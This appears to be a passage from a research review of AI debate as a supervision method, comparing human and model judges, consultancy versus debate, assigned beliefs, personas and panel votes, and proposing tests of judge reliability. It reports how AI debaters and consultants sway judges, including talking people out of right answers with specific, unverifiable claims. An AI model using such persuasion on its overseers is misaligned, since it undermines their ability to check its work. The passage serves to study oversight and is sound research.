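|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Wrong at first, then switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

People who had a wrong answer corrected it about as often with a consultant as with a debate, but a consultant talked many people out of a right answer, which a debate rarely did. The opponent in a debate seems to have helped mostly by giving people who were right a reason to keep their answer.

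Prior views still affected accuracy after the debate. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still gave the wrong answer. Among those who began with the true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. A separate group, asked a related question that the debate had not covered, was right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

### Model judges and the beliefs they were given

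Without any instructions about what to believe, the five commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some judges to hold the false general belief and others the true one. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given the false belief, and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given the true one. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but debate moved it slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

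These results are hard to compare with the human ones. The models had instructions to answer from the given point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have understood the argument but followed the first instruction. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it did for many of their human participants. That would also explain why hidden stories produced larger gains than visible programs.

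When judges discussed their answers with each other, the number of judges on each side also influenced them. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges whom the researchers had given the true belief dropped the right answer 25.8% of the time, even though they had reported more confidence than those given the false belief, who adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. The same pattern appeared in panels of seven (16.5% and 8.6%), but it reversed in panels that mixed different models.

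The researchers say this may mean that false positions were more persuasive, or that models held more firmly to a false belief they had been given. Requiring the three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, though that difference could also be due to chance.

Talking it over after the debate made no difference for people, but combining their separate votes looked useful. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after. Giving confident people more weight raised it to 65.3%.

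### Why did personas help in one study?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found model judges that did better than people. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the human judges held mainstream views, and the rest believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The debaters and consultants, all GPT-4o, could cite sources, and the judges could question them.

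People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The published figures imply that judges with mainstream views switched answers in the same pattern as in the study of scientific topics. They corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between debate and consultancy. The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well.

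The researchers then gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

The two studies' instructions differed in how far they dictated the answer. A judge told that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft can hardly say the United States restricted an existing market for them. But a persona that distrusts vaccines can still use what GPT-4o knows about how long droplets from talking stay in the air. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly suggests that the studies may differ in how strongly the given beliefs overrode the models' knowledge.

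This explains why personas might do little harm, but not why they raised accuracy by about eight points. Debaters adapting to the persona can account for only about one of those points. Closer imitation of people doesn't explain the gain either, because after debates GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without them. Describing a person may have led the model to read the debate differently, but testing this fairly would require personas with irrelevant details and equally long instructions with no persona. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so the result is limited evidence about weaker supervisors.

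Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on 184 claims about climate, to see whether their findings extended beyond COVID-19. No people judged these claims, so this test cannot show whether personas would beat human judges on another subject. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge who accepted every claim would look accurate.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate the effects of the argument, the speaker and the judge's prior view on the verdict by changing one and keeping the other two fixed. The table shows how each change would affect the verdict of a judge who relied entirely on one of the three.

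| Change | Relies on the argument | Relies on the speaker | Relies on its prior view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a sound objection with a flawed one from the same critic | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Attribute the same objection to a less reliable critic | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Use judges with opposite prior views | Verdicts agree | Verdicts agree | Verdicts differ |

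The studies with people used judges with opposite views. On the scientific topics, the accuracy gap between people with true and false general beliefs narrowed from 42 points to 26 after debate. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given one belief or the other in its instructions, the gap widened from 78 points to 85. So people's verdicts depended partly on the debate and partly on what they already believed, while this model's depended almost entirely on the belief it was given.

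Trust in the speaker cannot explain why people moved towards the truth in those debates, because both debaters were copies of one model with assigned sides. Something in the text must have persuaded them, but they did not necessarily verify it, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. In one debate, a debater cited the year the supersonic airliner Concorde entered service. A participant who had never heard of Concorde could not check the date, and may have found it more believable than a general denial because it was specific. Giving the opponent equally specific invented dates would test this.

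The proposer and critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment have different roles, so a judge could defer to the critic because of its role rather than its arguments. The experiment compared debates with and without a critic, but did not vary how sound an objection was or who seemed to have made it. It shows that the critic influenced the verdicts in three pairs, but evidence of how it did so has to come from the written checks.

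Experiments on legal disputes show why a judge that arguments do not sway is also hard to interpret. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the original judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and 20 versions of similar and different models judged them. Each advocate argued both sides of each case equally often on average, so each would have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. The best advocate beat the worst in 63% to 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

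GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by who wrote the arguments, because it could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, 58% of its verdicts changed, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it saw only an argument against the verdict it had given without any arguments, it switched 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini.

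Developers could run similar tests on a judge before relying on it. They could give it sound objections to incorrect programs, along with objections that invent a failure in programs known to be correct. A judge that checks the objections will reject the incorrect programs and accept the correct ones. A judge that defers to the critic will reject both, and one that ignores the critic will give the same verdicts as it gives without the objections.
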